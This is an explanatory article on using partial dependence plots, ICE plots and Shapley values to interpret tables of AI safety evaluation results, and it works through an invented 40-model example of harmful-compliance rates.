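# Explaining AI evaluation results with partial dependence, Shapley values and interaction analysis

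## What does it mean to explain evaluation results after the fact?

An AI evaluation is a test, or more often a large batch of tests, of how an AI system behaves. Safety evaluators measure how often a chatbot carries out harmful requests, refuses harmless ones, or hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact), and how much its answers rely on stereotypes. Once they have tested enough systems, they can put the results in a table and look for patterns, such as whether larger systems behave better, whether safety training helps and does so equally for all systems, and whether the wording of the test changes the answer. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study such questions with tools that include partial dependence plots, Shapley values and measures of interaction.

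Explaining results after the fact means explaining them once testing is over. The analyst usually works from the existing table, without training new systems or running new tests.

### Rows, features and outcomes

An evaluation table has one row for each tested system, or one for each combination of system and test configuration. Its columns hold an outcome score and features such as the system's size or the type of safety tuning it received. The analyst chooses what counts as a row, and that choice limits what the analysis can be about.

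In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compiled a table in which each row describes one of 92 open language models. The models have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The features include the parameter count, the amount of training text, the share of computer code in that text and details of the architecture. The outcomes are scores on 12 public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

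A model can have several scores on the same test, though. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because two groups ran it with different testing software. One remedy is to give each combination of model and test set-up its own row. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this in *SafetyRepro* for three models and five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, implicit hate speech and exaggerated refusal. They varied the prompt template (the fixed wording around each question), the randomness of the model's output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule, which gave 612 valid combinations.

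Each row can also be a single test item. *PHRBench* (2026) adds false statements to science and coding questions and examines how 18 models respond. Part of its analysis uses 24 features of each altered prompt, such as its length and the kind of error it contains, to predict how likely models are to correct the error and still reach the right answer. Those features all describe prompts, so this part of the analysis can't show which properties of a model help it recover.

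Outcome scores are much easier to find than features. The repository that Batzner and colleagues built holds results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 reporting formats. Averaged over those formats, only 3% of records include the model's parameter count, and 23% include the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Anyone who wants a usable table has to fill in the missing features. Liu and colleagues collected features from papers and model pages. Because many developers had not published what was in their training data, Liu and colleagues also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, sorted the texts by type, and used the mix as a stand-in for the training data.

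### An invented table of 40 models

The later arithmetic uses a small example with invented numbers. It has forty models, each either small (7 or 13 billion parameters) or large (34 or 70 billion). Some have had safety tuning, which is extra training to turn down harmful requests. The outcome is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Models in the same size category and with the same tuning status all have the same rate.

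| Group | Harmful-compliance rate | Models in the balanced table | Models in the lopsided table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | 0.60 | 10 | 18 |
| Large, untuned | 0.70 | 10 | 2 |
| Small, tuned | 0.50 | 10 | 2 |
| Large, tuned | 0.10 | 10 | 18 |

Without safety tuning, the large models comply somewhat more than the small ones. With it, they comply far less.

The rates are the same in both tables, but the mix of models differs, and this changes the simplest summary an evaluator might compute. In the balanced table, small models average 0.55 and large ones 0.40, a gap of 0.15. In the lopsided table, the averages are 0.59 and 0.16, a gap of 0.43, because nearly all the large models there are also the tuned ones. Collections of released models can easily look like this, since a company that spends heavily on a large model has good reason to tune it before release.

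Planned studies can have uneven counts too. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid workers to try to get harmful answers from models of three sizes and four types. Of the 38,961 recorded attacks, 17,739 targeted one of the twelve combinations of size and type, because the team needed those conversations as training data.

### Fitting a surrogate and questioning it

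The analysis has two steps. First the analyst fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the features. Then the analyst puts questions to the surrogate, for instance by changing one feature in a row and watching the prediction move. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of language models that grade student answers, keeps the steps cleanly apart. It fits "proxy models" that predict how well the graders' marks agree from 33 features, such as the model's family and size and the length and style of the prompt. Nobody was meant to use these proxies for prediction. They exist so that SHAP, a family of methods and software for computing Shapley values, has something to work on. (A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.)

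That study and the ones by Liu, by Li and in *PHRBench* all use boosted decision trees as the surrogate. A decision tree sends each row down a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "more than 20 billion parameters?", until the row reaches a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence. As *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) describes it, the procedure picks each new tree so that adding it to the current model reduces the loss, a measure of the gap between predictions and outcomes. The final prediction is a sum over all the trees:

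prediction(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where x is a row's features and each f is one tree. The widely used version that Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin presented in *XGBoost* (2016) also penalises complicated trees, to keep the model from memorising its data.

On the balanced table the procedure runs as follows. It starts from the overall average, 0.475. The single split that helps most is on safety tuning, so the first tree adds 0.175 for untuned models and subtracts 0.175 for tuned ones, which gives predictions of 0.65 and 0.30. The errors left over are −0.05 for small untuned models, +0.05 for large untuned, +0.20 for small tuned and −0.20 for large tuned. If the second tree may split twice in a row, on size and then on tuning, it has a leaf for each group and removes these errors completely. (Real software adds only a fraction of each correction and uses many more trees.)

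Suppose instead that the analyst allows only one split per tree. Each tree then depends on size or tuning but not both, so a sum of such trees can't make the effect of size depend on tuning. The best-fitting sum predicts 0.725 for small untuned models, 0.575 for large untuned, 0.375 for small tuned and 0.225 for large tuned. This surrogate predicts that large untuned models are safer than small untuned ones, which is backwards. Questioning the surrogate in the second step can't correct this error, however carefully it is done.

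So the surrogate needs to be tested before anyone interprets it, usually on rows held out from fitting. When Liu and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA, always guessing the median score was off by 3.72 percentage points on average. A surrogate with only model size and amount of training text was off by 2.75 points, and one with further features by 2.29. The extra features therefore carry some information, but the models' scores on this benchmark are close together, and the surrogate accounts for only part of the spread.

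Analysts use boosted trees more out of habit than necessity. *TabArena* (2025) compared prediction methods on 51 small and medium-sized data sets and found that newer neural networks do as well or better. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, a foundation model for tables, predicted better than boosted trees on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults, and its relative advantage tended to be larger on the smaller data sets. Evaluation tables are often much smaller than the data sets in these studies, so an analyst with 40 or 90 rows has good reason to try more than one kind of surrogate.

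### Surrogate, data or process

The claim that "size matters for harmful compliance" may describe the surrogate, the table, or the process of building and testing AI systems that produced the table. The answer can differ a great deal depending on which is meant, but *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) notes that in practice it is often unclear whether such a statement is about a model or about the process behind the data.

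An analyst worried that the lopsided table has only 40 rows might limit the surrogate to one tree with one split. The best split is on safety tuning, and the surrogate predicts 0.61 for untuned models and 0.14 for tuned ones. It doesn't use size, so a method that describes only the surrogate will give size no credit. In the data, however, harmful compliance differs by 0.43 between small and large models. In the invented process that generated the data, going from small to large raises harmful compliance by 0.10 without safety tuning and lowers it by 0.40 with it.

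Which of these an analyst should care about depends on the job. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank with a biology laboratory. The bank's model decides who gets a loan, so a rejected applicant wants to know about that particular model. The biologists fit a model to find out which genes govern a response to a cancer drug, so any other model that fits as well would do. A safety evaluator is nearly always in the biologists' position, because the surrogate has no effect on what the chatbot does.

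Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two jobs model audit and scientific inference, and argue that much of the confusion over explanation methods comes from mixing them up. They recommend doing the audit first, because people need some reason to trust a surrogate before they learn from it. They also say that, without further assumptions, such an analysis reveals only associations, which may or may not be causal.

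Even for associations, the surrogate's explanation can misrepresent the process for several reasons, which Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) separate in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. The surrogate may be systematically wrong, like the one-split trees above. It also depends on the sample, so another 40 models from the same process would have produced a different surrogate and a different explanation. The explanation is also usually an average over a limited number of rows, which adds noise. The choice of surrogate can change the results too. *Technical Report* (2019), a paper on partial dependence, fits different models to the same New York rent data and gets meaningfully different curves for the effect of an extra bathroom.

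Sometimes an evaluator can skip the surrogate. Li and colleagues wanted to know how often a change of test set-up reverses which of two models scores higher. They had run all three models under the same set-ups, so they counted the reversals directly. They used boosted trees and SHAP for the separate question of which part of the set-up was responsible. In general, counting or averaging seems easier to defend than using a surrogate when the table already holds the needed comparisons. A surrogate is more useful when there are many features and most of their combinations are missing.

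### How this differs from explaining a single answer

Shapley values are also used for a different purpose, explaining why one model gave one answer. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language models, includes a class of methods that work on input tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Such a method might trace a refusal to the word "explosive" in the prompt. The explanation concerns one model and one prompt, and the analyst can test it by deleting the word and running the model again.

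In an evaluation table, the features describe whole systems and tests, and the question is why some systems comply with 60% of harmful requests and others with 10%. An evaluator can change some features, such as the prompt template, in an afternoon. But changing the share of code in the training data means training another model, which nobody will do for most rows. The explanation then has to rely on the surrogate's prediction for the altered system instead of a test result.

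### Why a ranking is not enough

These analyses most often produce a ranked list of features. In *PHRBench*, prompt length ranks first, with 20.7% of the total SHAP contribution. This share helps an evaluator decide what to look at next, but it doesn't show whether longer prompts help or hurt, or whether the effect levels off. For that, the evaluator needs a response curve, which shows how the predicted outcome changes as the feature changes. The standard way to draw one is with partial dependence, which is the surrogate's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every row.

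A curve can show the direction and shape of a feature's effect. In the table of Liu and colleagues, code share is an influential feature both for HumanEval, a test of writing programs, and for several tests of ordinary language. But above roughly 20 to 25% code, the surrogate's predictions rise for HumanEval and fall for the language tests. TruthfulQA scores seem to fall and then recover as models grow, which a single number for the effect of size would hide. Safety evaluators also have a practical reason to look for a threshold, a value around which the outcome changes much faster than elsewhere, because rules and internal policies often need a cut-off.

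A curve can still mislead if it averages over groups that behave differently. In the balanced version of the invented table, harmful compliance is 0.15 lower on average for large models than for small ones. A developer who relies on that average and scales an untuned model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters will see harmful compliance rise by 0.10. The average is correct, but it doesn't help this developer because the effect of size depends on tuning. This dependence is called an interaction, which is the part of the features' joint effect that the sum of their separate effects doesn't account for.

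The red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues show a similar pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly, became harder to attack as they grew. Size made little difference for the other three types of model. One of those types drafted 16 answers and kept the ones that a scoring model rated least harmful, and it was the hardest to attack at every size. In a ranking, both results would count toward "type of safety measure", although larger models were safer only with reinforcement learning.

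## What does partial dependence show?

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed partial dependence alongside gradient boosting, because nobody can draw a function of ten or twenty features. Write f(v, C) for the surrogate's prediction when the feature of interest has the value v and the other features have the values C. Partial dependence is the expected prediction over the distribution of C:

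PD(v) = E[f(v, C)]

The analyst doesn't know that distribution, so the n rows of the table stand in for it:

PD(v) ≈ (1/n) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, c_n)]

where cᵢ is the set of other feature values in row i. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Write the first grid value into every row and leave the other columns alone.
3. Get the surrogate's prediction for each altered row.
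4. Average the predictions.
5. Repeat for the other grid values and plot the averages.

For a feature with categories, such as the type of safety tuning, the result is one average per category.

This example uses the balanced table of 40 invented models and a surrogate that reproduces its four rates. With every row set to "small", the surrogate predicts 0.60 for the 20 untuned models and 0.50 for the 20 tuned ones, so the average is 0.55. With every row set to "large", it predicts 0.70 and 0.10, and the average is 0.40.

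Partial dependence gives the same two numbers for the lopsided table, although the raw averages there are 0.59 for small models and 0.16 for large ones. This table also has 20 tuned and 20 untuned models, and partial dependence uses that same mix at both sizes, which is its main advantage over comparing raw averages. But the predictions for large untuned models now rest on only two real models, and if size and tuning were more strongly correlated, there might be none.

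*Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes a faster way to compute partial dependence for some tree-based surrogates. At a split on the feature of interest, the method follows the matching branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The results are usually close to those of the slower method, but they can differ when features are correlated. Suppose a tree fitted to the lopsided table splits on size first and on tuning second. Of the 20 small models, 18 are untuned, so the faster method gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59 for small models. It gives 0.16 for large models, and both values match the raw averages. A tree with the same predictions but the splits in the opposite order would give 0.55 and 0.40.

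### One line for each row

The falling curve for the balanced table hides the rise in harmful compliance among untuned models. The third step of the calculation produces a prediction for each row, but the fourth step averages these predictions, so the rise no longer shows. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, suggested plotting the predictions for each row instead. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one line per row, showing how the prediction for that row changes as the feature changes. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines.

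For the balanced table, 20 lines rise from 0.60 to 0.70 and 20 fall from 0.50 to 0.10. If size and tuning didn't interact in the surrogate, all the lines would be parallel, as they are for the surrogate limited to one split per tree, which predicts a fall of 0.15 for both groups. Both this surrogate and the correct one have a partial dependence curve that runs from 0.55 to 0.40, so we can tell them apart from the individual lines but not from the average curve.

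When lines start at very different heights, their slopes are hard to compare by eye. A centred plot subtracts each line's value at a chosen starting point, usually the feature's lowest value. In the example, every line then starts at zero, and the two groups end at +0.10 and −0.40.

The average is most misleading when the lines cross and their slopes cancel out. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which a feature had a slope of −5 in about half the rows and +5 in the rest. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, although the feature mattered in every row. They found a similar pattern in data from a clinical trial of 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The average prediction was about the same for both treatments, but switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted depression score by up to 3 points in either direction.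 The surrogate mostly predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

Lines that aren't parallel may reflect noise that the surrogate has picked up, so the same paper includes a visual test. The analyst generates 19 artificial data sets in which the feature has no interactions, fits the same kind of surrogate to each, and hides the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. If someone can pick out the real plot, the interaction is statistically significant at the 5% level. The real plot stood out for the depression data but was much easier to confuse with the others for a data set on wine quality.

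An ICE plot also doesn't show which other feature makes the lines diverge. One option is to colour the lines by a second feature, which is what revealed the role of marital status. Another is to draw a separate partial dependence curve for each group. Julia Herbinger has developed methods that search for suitable groups automatically by repeatedly splitting the data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends routinely adding ICE lines or separate curves. It seems sensible to do the same for safety evaluations, where tuning status is an obvious feature to split on.

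### Slopes, plateaus and steps

The slope of the curve is the change in the average prediction per unit of the feature. A plateau means the average no longer changes, though individual lines may still rise and fall. A step is a sudden change between two neighbouring values. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a textbook chapter by Christoph Molnar, the predicted number of bicycle rentals rises with temperature up to about 20°C, levels off, then drops slightly around 30°C.

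The same model predicts no fall in rentals as wind speed increases from 25 to 35 km/h. Molnar would expect a fall, and points out that the data include few such windy days. A flat stretch like this could mean that the feature has stopped mattering or that the surrogate had too little data to learn from. Readers can't tell which unless the plot shows how many rows lie at each value, with tick marks along the axis or a histogram.

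Steps need the same check. In the invented table, the curve drops from 0.55 to 0.40 somewhere between 13 and 34 billion parameters. A tree has to split at a particular number, perhaps 23.5 billion, so the plot will show a sharp drop there even though nobody tested a model near that size. The clinical guide reports a "threshold effect" for a heart measurement that has only three categories, so any difference between neighbouring categories will look like a step.

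Tick marks show only the distribution of one feature. To show which combinations of features occur in the data, Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE line at the row's actual value. The rest of the line shows what the surrogate predicts when that value is changed. In their wine data, the predicted score of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose again as pH increased, but there were no dots on the rising part. The surrogate had probably carried over a trend from wines with more alcohol.

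### Grid and scale

The grid can leave out part of the curve. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.inspection.partial dependence*, the default grid is 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. In a table of 92 models, this range excludes about five models at each end, and the largest models may be the ones a safety evaluator cares about most.

Equal spacing also works poorly for parameter counts. In the table of Liu and colleagues, 100 equally spaced points from the smallest model to the largest would be about 1.1 billion parameters apart, and only one would fall below 1 billion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends quantiles or values sampled from the data instead, because an even grid puts many points in the gaps between ordinary values and outliers. The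 table has so few models that an analyst can use every size in it.

The scale of the outcome also affects partial dependence. Some surrogates predict log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. They do so when each row is a single request with a yes-or-no result, or when the analyst converts the rates before fitting. For large models in the balanced table, the rates of 0.70 and 0.10 become log-odds of 0.85 and −2.20. These average −0.67, which corresponds to a rate of 0.34 instead of 0.40. The result for small models stays at 0.55, so the apparent benefit of size grows from 0.15 to 0.21 even though the surrogate's predictions haven't changed.

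Whether ICE lines are parallel can depend on the scale as well. If a change lowers every model's log-odds of complying by 1, the lines are parallel on the log-odds scale. They aren't parallel on the probability scale, where a model that complied with 50% of harmful requests drops to 27% and one that complied with 10% drops to 4%. An evaluator who wants to know how many harmful requests models will comply with should average probabilities. Scikit-learn may not do this by default, because it uses its shortcut for the tree-based surrogates that support it, and the shortcut doesn't return probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes.

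### Two features at once

The same calculation works for a pair of features. The analyst writes a combination of two values into every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for every combination on a two-dimensional grid. The resulting surface is usually drawn as a heat map or contour plot. For size and tuning in the invented table, the surface consists of the four group rates. In a real table with more features, each point would be an average over the other features.

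If the two features don't interact in the surrogate, changing one of them has the same effect at every value of the other. Any departure from this pattern indicates an interaction, and the surface shows where it occurs. Friedman fitted boosted trees to the chemistry of 13,317 garnets to predict their titanium content. The surface for gallium and zirconium showed that neither element made much difference to the prediction when the other was at its lowest level, and that the effect of each grew as the other increased, which two separate curves could not have shown.

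A surface needs much more data than a curve, though. Ten values of each feature make 100 combinations, so a table of 40 models leaves at least 60 of them empty. The surrogate still returns a prediction for the empty combinations. Plotting the real models as dots on the surface shows which areas are empty.

### Confidence bands

A curve from 40 models is an estimate, and a band around it is meant to show how far off it could be. The easiest band to compute uses a single fitted surrogate. At each grid value, the analyst divides the standard deviation of the individual predictions by the square root of the number of rows. A 95% band extends about twice that amount on either side of the average prediction. In the balanced table, the band runs from 0.53 to 0.57 for small models and from 0.30 to 0.50 for large ones.

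This band covers only the error from averaging over a limited number of rows, not the error from fitting the surrogate to one particular sample. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel et al., 2026) measured both in simulations. For one feature that interacts with another, with well-tuned boosted trees and 1,250 rows, averaging caused only about 4% of the curve's variance, and fitting the surrogate caused the rest. The paper also proves that a centred curve has no averaging error if the feature has no interactions in the surrogate. The surrogate with one split per tree would therefore get a centred band of zero width, even though it is wrong about untuned models.

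To include the error from fitting, the analyst has to refit the surrogate. Molnar and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on partial dependence and the process behind the data, draw a random part of the table, fit a surrogate to it, compute the curve on the remaining rows, and repeat this about 15 times. The final curve is the average of the 15, and its band depends on how much they differ. But the refits share many of their rows, so they differ less than surrogates from fresh data would. The paper uses an approximate correction:

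variance of the average curve = (1/m + n_test/n_train) × variance between the m curves

Without the correction, only the 1/m term would remain. With 40 models, 25 of them used for fitting in each of 15 refits, the correction makes the band about three times as wide. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 rows, uncorrected 95% bands contained the right value (the average curve over all the surrogates that the procedure could produce) only 33 to 59% of the time. Corrected bands contained it 80 to 98% of the time. Beyond about 20 refits, the band hardly narrows, and it contains the right value less often.

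Refitting a model can change what an analyst concludes. In data on 918 heart patients, a variant of partial dependence that allows for correlated features showed a small bump in risk in middle age when applied to a single random forest. The bump became smoother after 15 refits, so at least part of it was due to the fitting. The 2020 paper on pitfalls gives a more extreme example, in which the feature has no effect on the outcome. With 100 rows, a single curve is misleading, and repeating the whole procedure on new samples shows how unstable it is.

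Small tables also leave few held-out rows to average over. Holding out a fifth of 40 models, for example, gives only eight. Heiß and colleagues found that averaging over the training rows instead added no noticeable bias to partial dependence. Using training rows or cross-validation (fitting on most of the rows, computing the curve on the rest, and repeating with different rows left out) usually gave smaller errors than using a single held-out set. Their smallest table in this comparison had 1,250 rows, so the result may not fully apply to a few dozen models.

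Filling in missing features, such as the make-up of the training data, adds more error. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) examines how this affects partial dependence and other methods. An uncertainty band computed as if the filled-in values were known will be too narrow. One remedy is to fill in the missing values several times, with different plausible values, and refit the surrogate each time.

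Refitting a model cannot reveal an error that every refit shares. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, two interacting features had a correlation of 0.9. For one of these features, systematic error made up more than 90% of the squared error in the curve from well-tuned boosted trees. The refits agreed closely, so a band based on their differences would have been narrow and in the wrong place.

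## How do Shapley values share out a score?

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. An evaluator may also want to explain the prediction for a single row. In the balanced table, the surrogate predicts that a large, tuned model carries out 10% of harmful requests, while the average over the table is 47.5%. The evaluator might ask how much of this gap is due to size and how much to tuning.

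Shapley values divide the gap among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together, based on what different subgroups would earn with and without each player. For a prediction, the features take the place of the players.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose an analyst guesses a model's score while learning its features one at a time. Before learning any features, the analyst guesses the average, 0.475. If the analyst learns the size first, the guess drops to 0.40, the average for large models, and then to 0.10 after learning the tuning. If tuning comes first, the guess drops to 0.30 and then to 0.10. Size gets more credit in the second order because it matters more among tuned models. Neither order is more correct, so a feature's Shapley value is the average of its credit in the two orders.

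| Order | Contribution of size | Contribution of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 0.40 − 0.475 = −0.075 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.300 |
| Tuning first | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.200 | 0.30 − 0.475 = −0.175 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.1375 | −0.2375 |

The two shares add up to −0.375, which is the whole gap between 0.475 and 0.10.

With more features there are more orders, but many of them give the same contribution, because only the set of features that come earlier matters, not their sequence. The usual formula therefore runs over sets:

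φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature, and 1/3 for the set with both others.

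### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies the four axioms listed in *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026). The shares add up to the prediction minus the average (completeness). Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes the expected prediction gets zero (dummy). If a prediction is the sum of two functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two (linearity). For boosted trees, linearity lets software calculate the shares for each tree separately and add them up.

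It is also the most disputed axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that other rules satisfy the remaining three. One such rule gives nothing to features with no effect and divides the gap equally among the rest, so size and tuning would each get −0.1875.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a different justification, based on consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, its share must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use two small trees to show that some older methods fail this test. The first tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and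 0 for everyone else. The second is the same except that a cough adds 10, with or without a fever. One older method credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. For a person with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, although cough matters more there. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the shares are unique only once the analyst has chosen the value function, the rule for computing v(S). The analyst can fill in absent features from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the features that are present. The two rules give the same values for the balanced table, where size and tuning are unrelated, but can give very different values when features are correlated.

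### Making the calculation feasible

The exact formula needs a value of v for every set of features, and the 24 prompt features in *PHRBench* form more than 16 million sets. The simplest shortcut is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on SHAP, describes this as the standard approach.

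Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP usually needs fewer predictions for the same accuracy. It samples sets of features and computes v for each. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v from ones and zeros marking which features the set contains. With the right weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. Very small and very large sets get the most weight, since they show most clearly what a feature does alone or as the last addition. With ten features, a set of one feature gets 70 times the weight of a set of five.

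TreeSHAP works only for trees and sums of trees, but it has no sampling error. When a split uses an absent feature, the default version follows both branches and weights them, much as scikit-learn's fast partial dependence method does. It tracks all the feature sets at once as it moves down the tree, so the work no longer doubles with each added feature. In the 2018 paper, explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features took 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that precise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for its kidney disease data.

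Speed matters less for evaluation tables. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so an analyst with 40 rows can compute exact Shapley values for almost any surrogate and needn't choose trees just to use TreeSHAP. These values are exact for the surrogate, which may still fit the data poorly.

### Bars and dots

To summarise a whole table, the analyst computes the shares for every row. The balanced table has four kinds of row. The last column below shows how the prediction would change if the model were in the other size category but had the same tuning status.

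| Group | Share of size | Share of tuning | Effect of switching size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | +0.0125 | +0.1125 | +0.10 |
| Large, untuned | −0.0125 | +0.2375 | −0.10 |
| Small, tuned | +0.1375 | −0.1125 | −0.40 |
| Large, tuned | −0.1375 | −0.2375 | +0.40 |

The most common summary is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, which drops the signs and averages over the rows. The means are 0.075 for size and 0.175 for tuning, or 30% and 70% of their total.

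These bars don't show the direction or shape of a feature's effect. The faulty surrogate with one split per tree, which wrongly predicts that large untuned models are safer than small untuned ones, also has mean absolute values of exactly 0.075 and 0.175. A surrogate in which large models were more dangerous could produce the same bars.

The bars also combine how strong an effect is with how common it is. Suppose an unusual training method adds 0.40 to the harmful-compliance rate of two models out of 40 and doesn't interact with any other feature. Its SHAP value is +0.38 for those two models and −0.02 for the other 38, so its mean absolute value is 0.038. A feature that adds 0.08 for half the models has a mean absolute value of 0.04, so the two bars are nearly the same length, although a safety evaluator would probably want to know about the first feature.

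A summary plot keeps this information. Each feature has its own line, with one dot per table row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is low or high. In a survival model fitted to data from 9,932 people, Lundberg and colleagues found that blood pressure had a large effect for only a minority, whose dots formed a long tail towards higher risk. The unusual training method would show up as two dots far from the rest.

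Summary plots can still mislead readers about the direction of an effect. In the balanced table, all the dots for small models have positive SHAP values and all the dots for large models have negative ones. A reader would conclude that larger models are safer, which is false for the 20 untuned models.

### Dependence plots and partial dependence curves

A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. It looks like a partial dependence curve made of dots, but dots at the same feature value can lie at different heights. This vertical scatter comes from interactions in the surrogate. In the survival model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. Colouring the dots by age made this difference visible.

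In the balanced table, the dots for small models lie at +0.0125 and +0.1375, and those for large models at −0.0125 and −0.1375. Their averages, +0.075 and −0.075, match the partial dependence curve minus the overall average. The scatter also shows that the effect of size depends on something else, and colouring the dots by tuning status would show that it depends on tuning.

But the dots don't show what happens to an individual model when its size changes. From small to large, the dots for untuned models fall by 0.025, while their ICE lines rise by 0.10. With two features, the change in the dots is the average of the 0.15 fall over all models and the 0.10 rise among untuned ones. The rest of the interaction goes into the shares for tuning.

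*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch in a model of heart disease. Among patients similar to one 43-year-old, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but increasing only this patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The paper proposes taking the rows in a region, changing the feature in each, and drawing the largest and smallest resulting changes on the plot as an envelope. If the envelope is wide, readers should not treat the dots as a response curve. For a small table, plotting the ICE lines next to the dots shows much the same thing.

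Dependence plots do show the response exactly when the surrogate is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one feature each. All the dots then lie on a single curve. The same paper turns this into an approximate test. If, for each feature, the variance of its SHAP values among rows with the same feature value averages at most ε, then some additive model approximates the surrogate with a mean squared error of at most M²ε. In the balanced table, ε is 0.0039 and the limit is 0.0156, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.125, exactly the one-split surrogate's error in every group.

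### Columns and scales that mislead

Many surrogates accept only numbers, so analysts often convert a category such as the type of safety tuning into one-hot columns. Each type gets a column that holds 1 for models of that type and 0 for the others. SHAP then gives each column its own share, including the columns that hold 0, so a model can get credit for *not* having a certain type of tuning. The original feature's credit is also split across several columns, which alone may lower its ranking.

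Kumar and colleagues work out the extreme case of a redundant column. Suppose the balanced table has one column for "tuned" and another for "untuned", and the value function reflects the fact that either column determines the other. For a large, tuned model, each tuning column gets −0.108, and size's share goes from −0.1375 to −0.158. Size now ranks first for this model, although the surrogate's predictions haven't changed. Over the whole table, the mean absolute value is 0.083 for size and 0.0875 for each tuning column, so tuning's clear lead has almost disappeared. Adding up the two columns' signed shares within each row before averaging removes most of this distortion, and treating the columns as a single player from the start removes all of it.

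Shares can also be misread when the surrogate predicts log-odds, because the shares are then in log-odds too, as in the published plots of the survival model. For the large, tuned model, the share for size is −0.77 and the share for tuning is −1.19. A reader could mistake −0.77 for a fall of 77 percentage points, but its equivalent in percentage points depends on the starting rate. Subtracting 0.77 from the average log-odds, which correspond to a rate of 0.44, lowers the rate by 17 points. If the share for tuning is added first, subtracting 0.77 lowers the rate by 9 points. An evaluator who wants to report percentage points should compute the Shapley values from predicted rates.

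### Additive shares for effects that don't add up

A more basic objection is that one number per feature can't describe how features work together. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Knowing only some of them leaves the expected prediction at zero, so v(S) is zero unless S contains every feature. Every feature therefore gets the same share, even if one value is very large and another very small.

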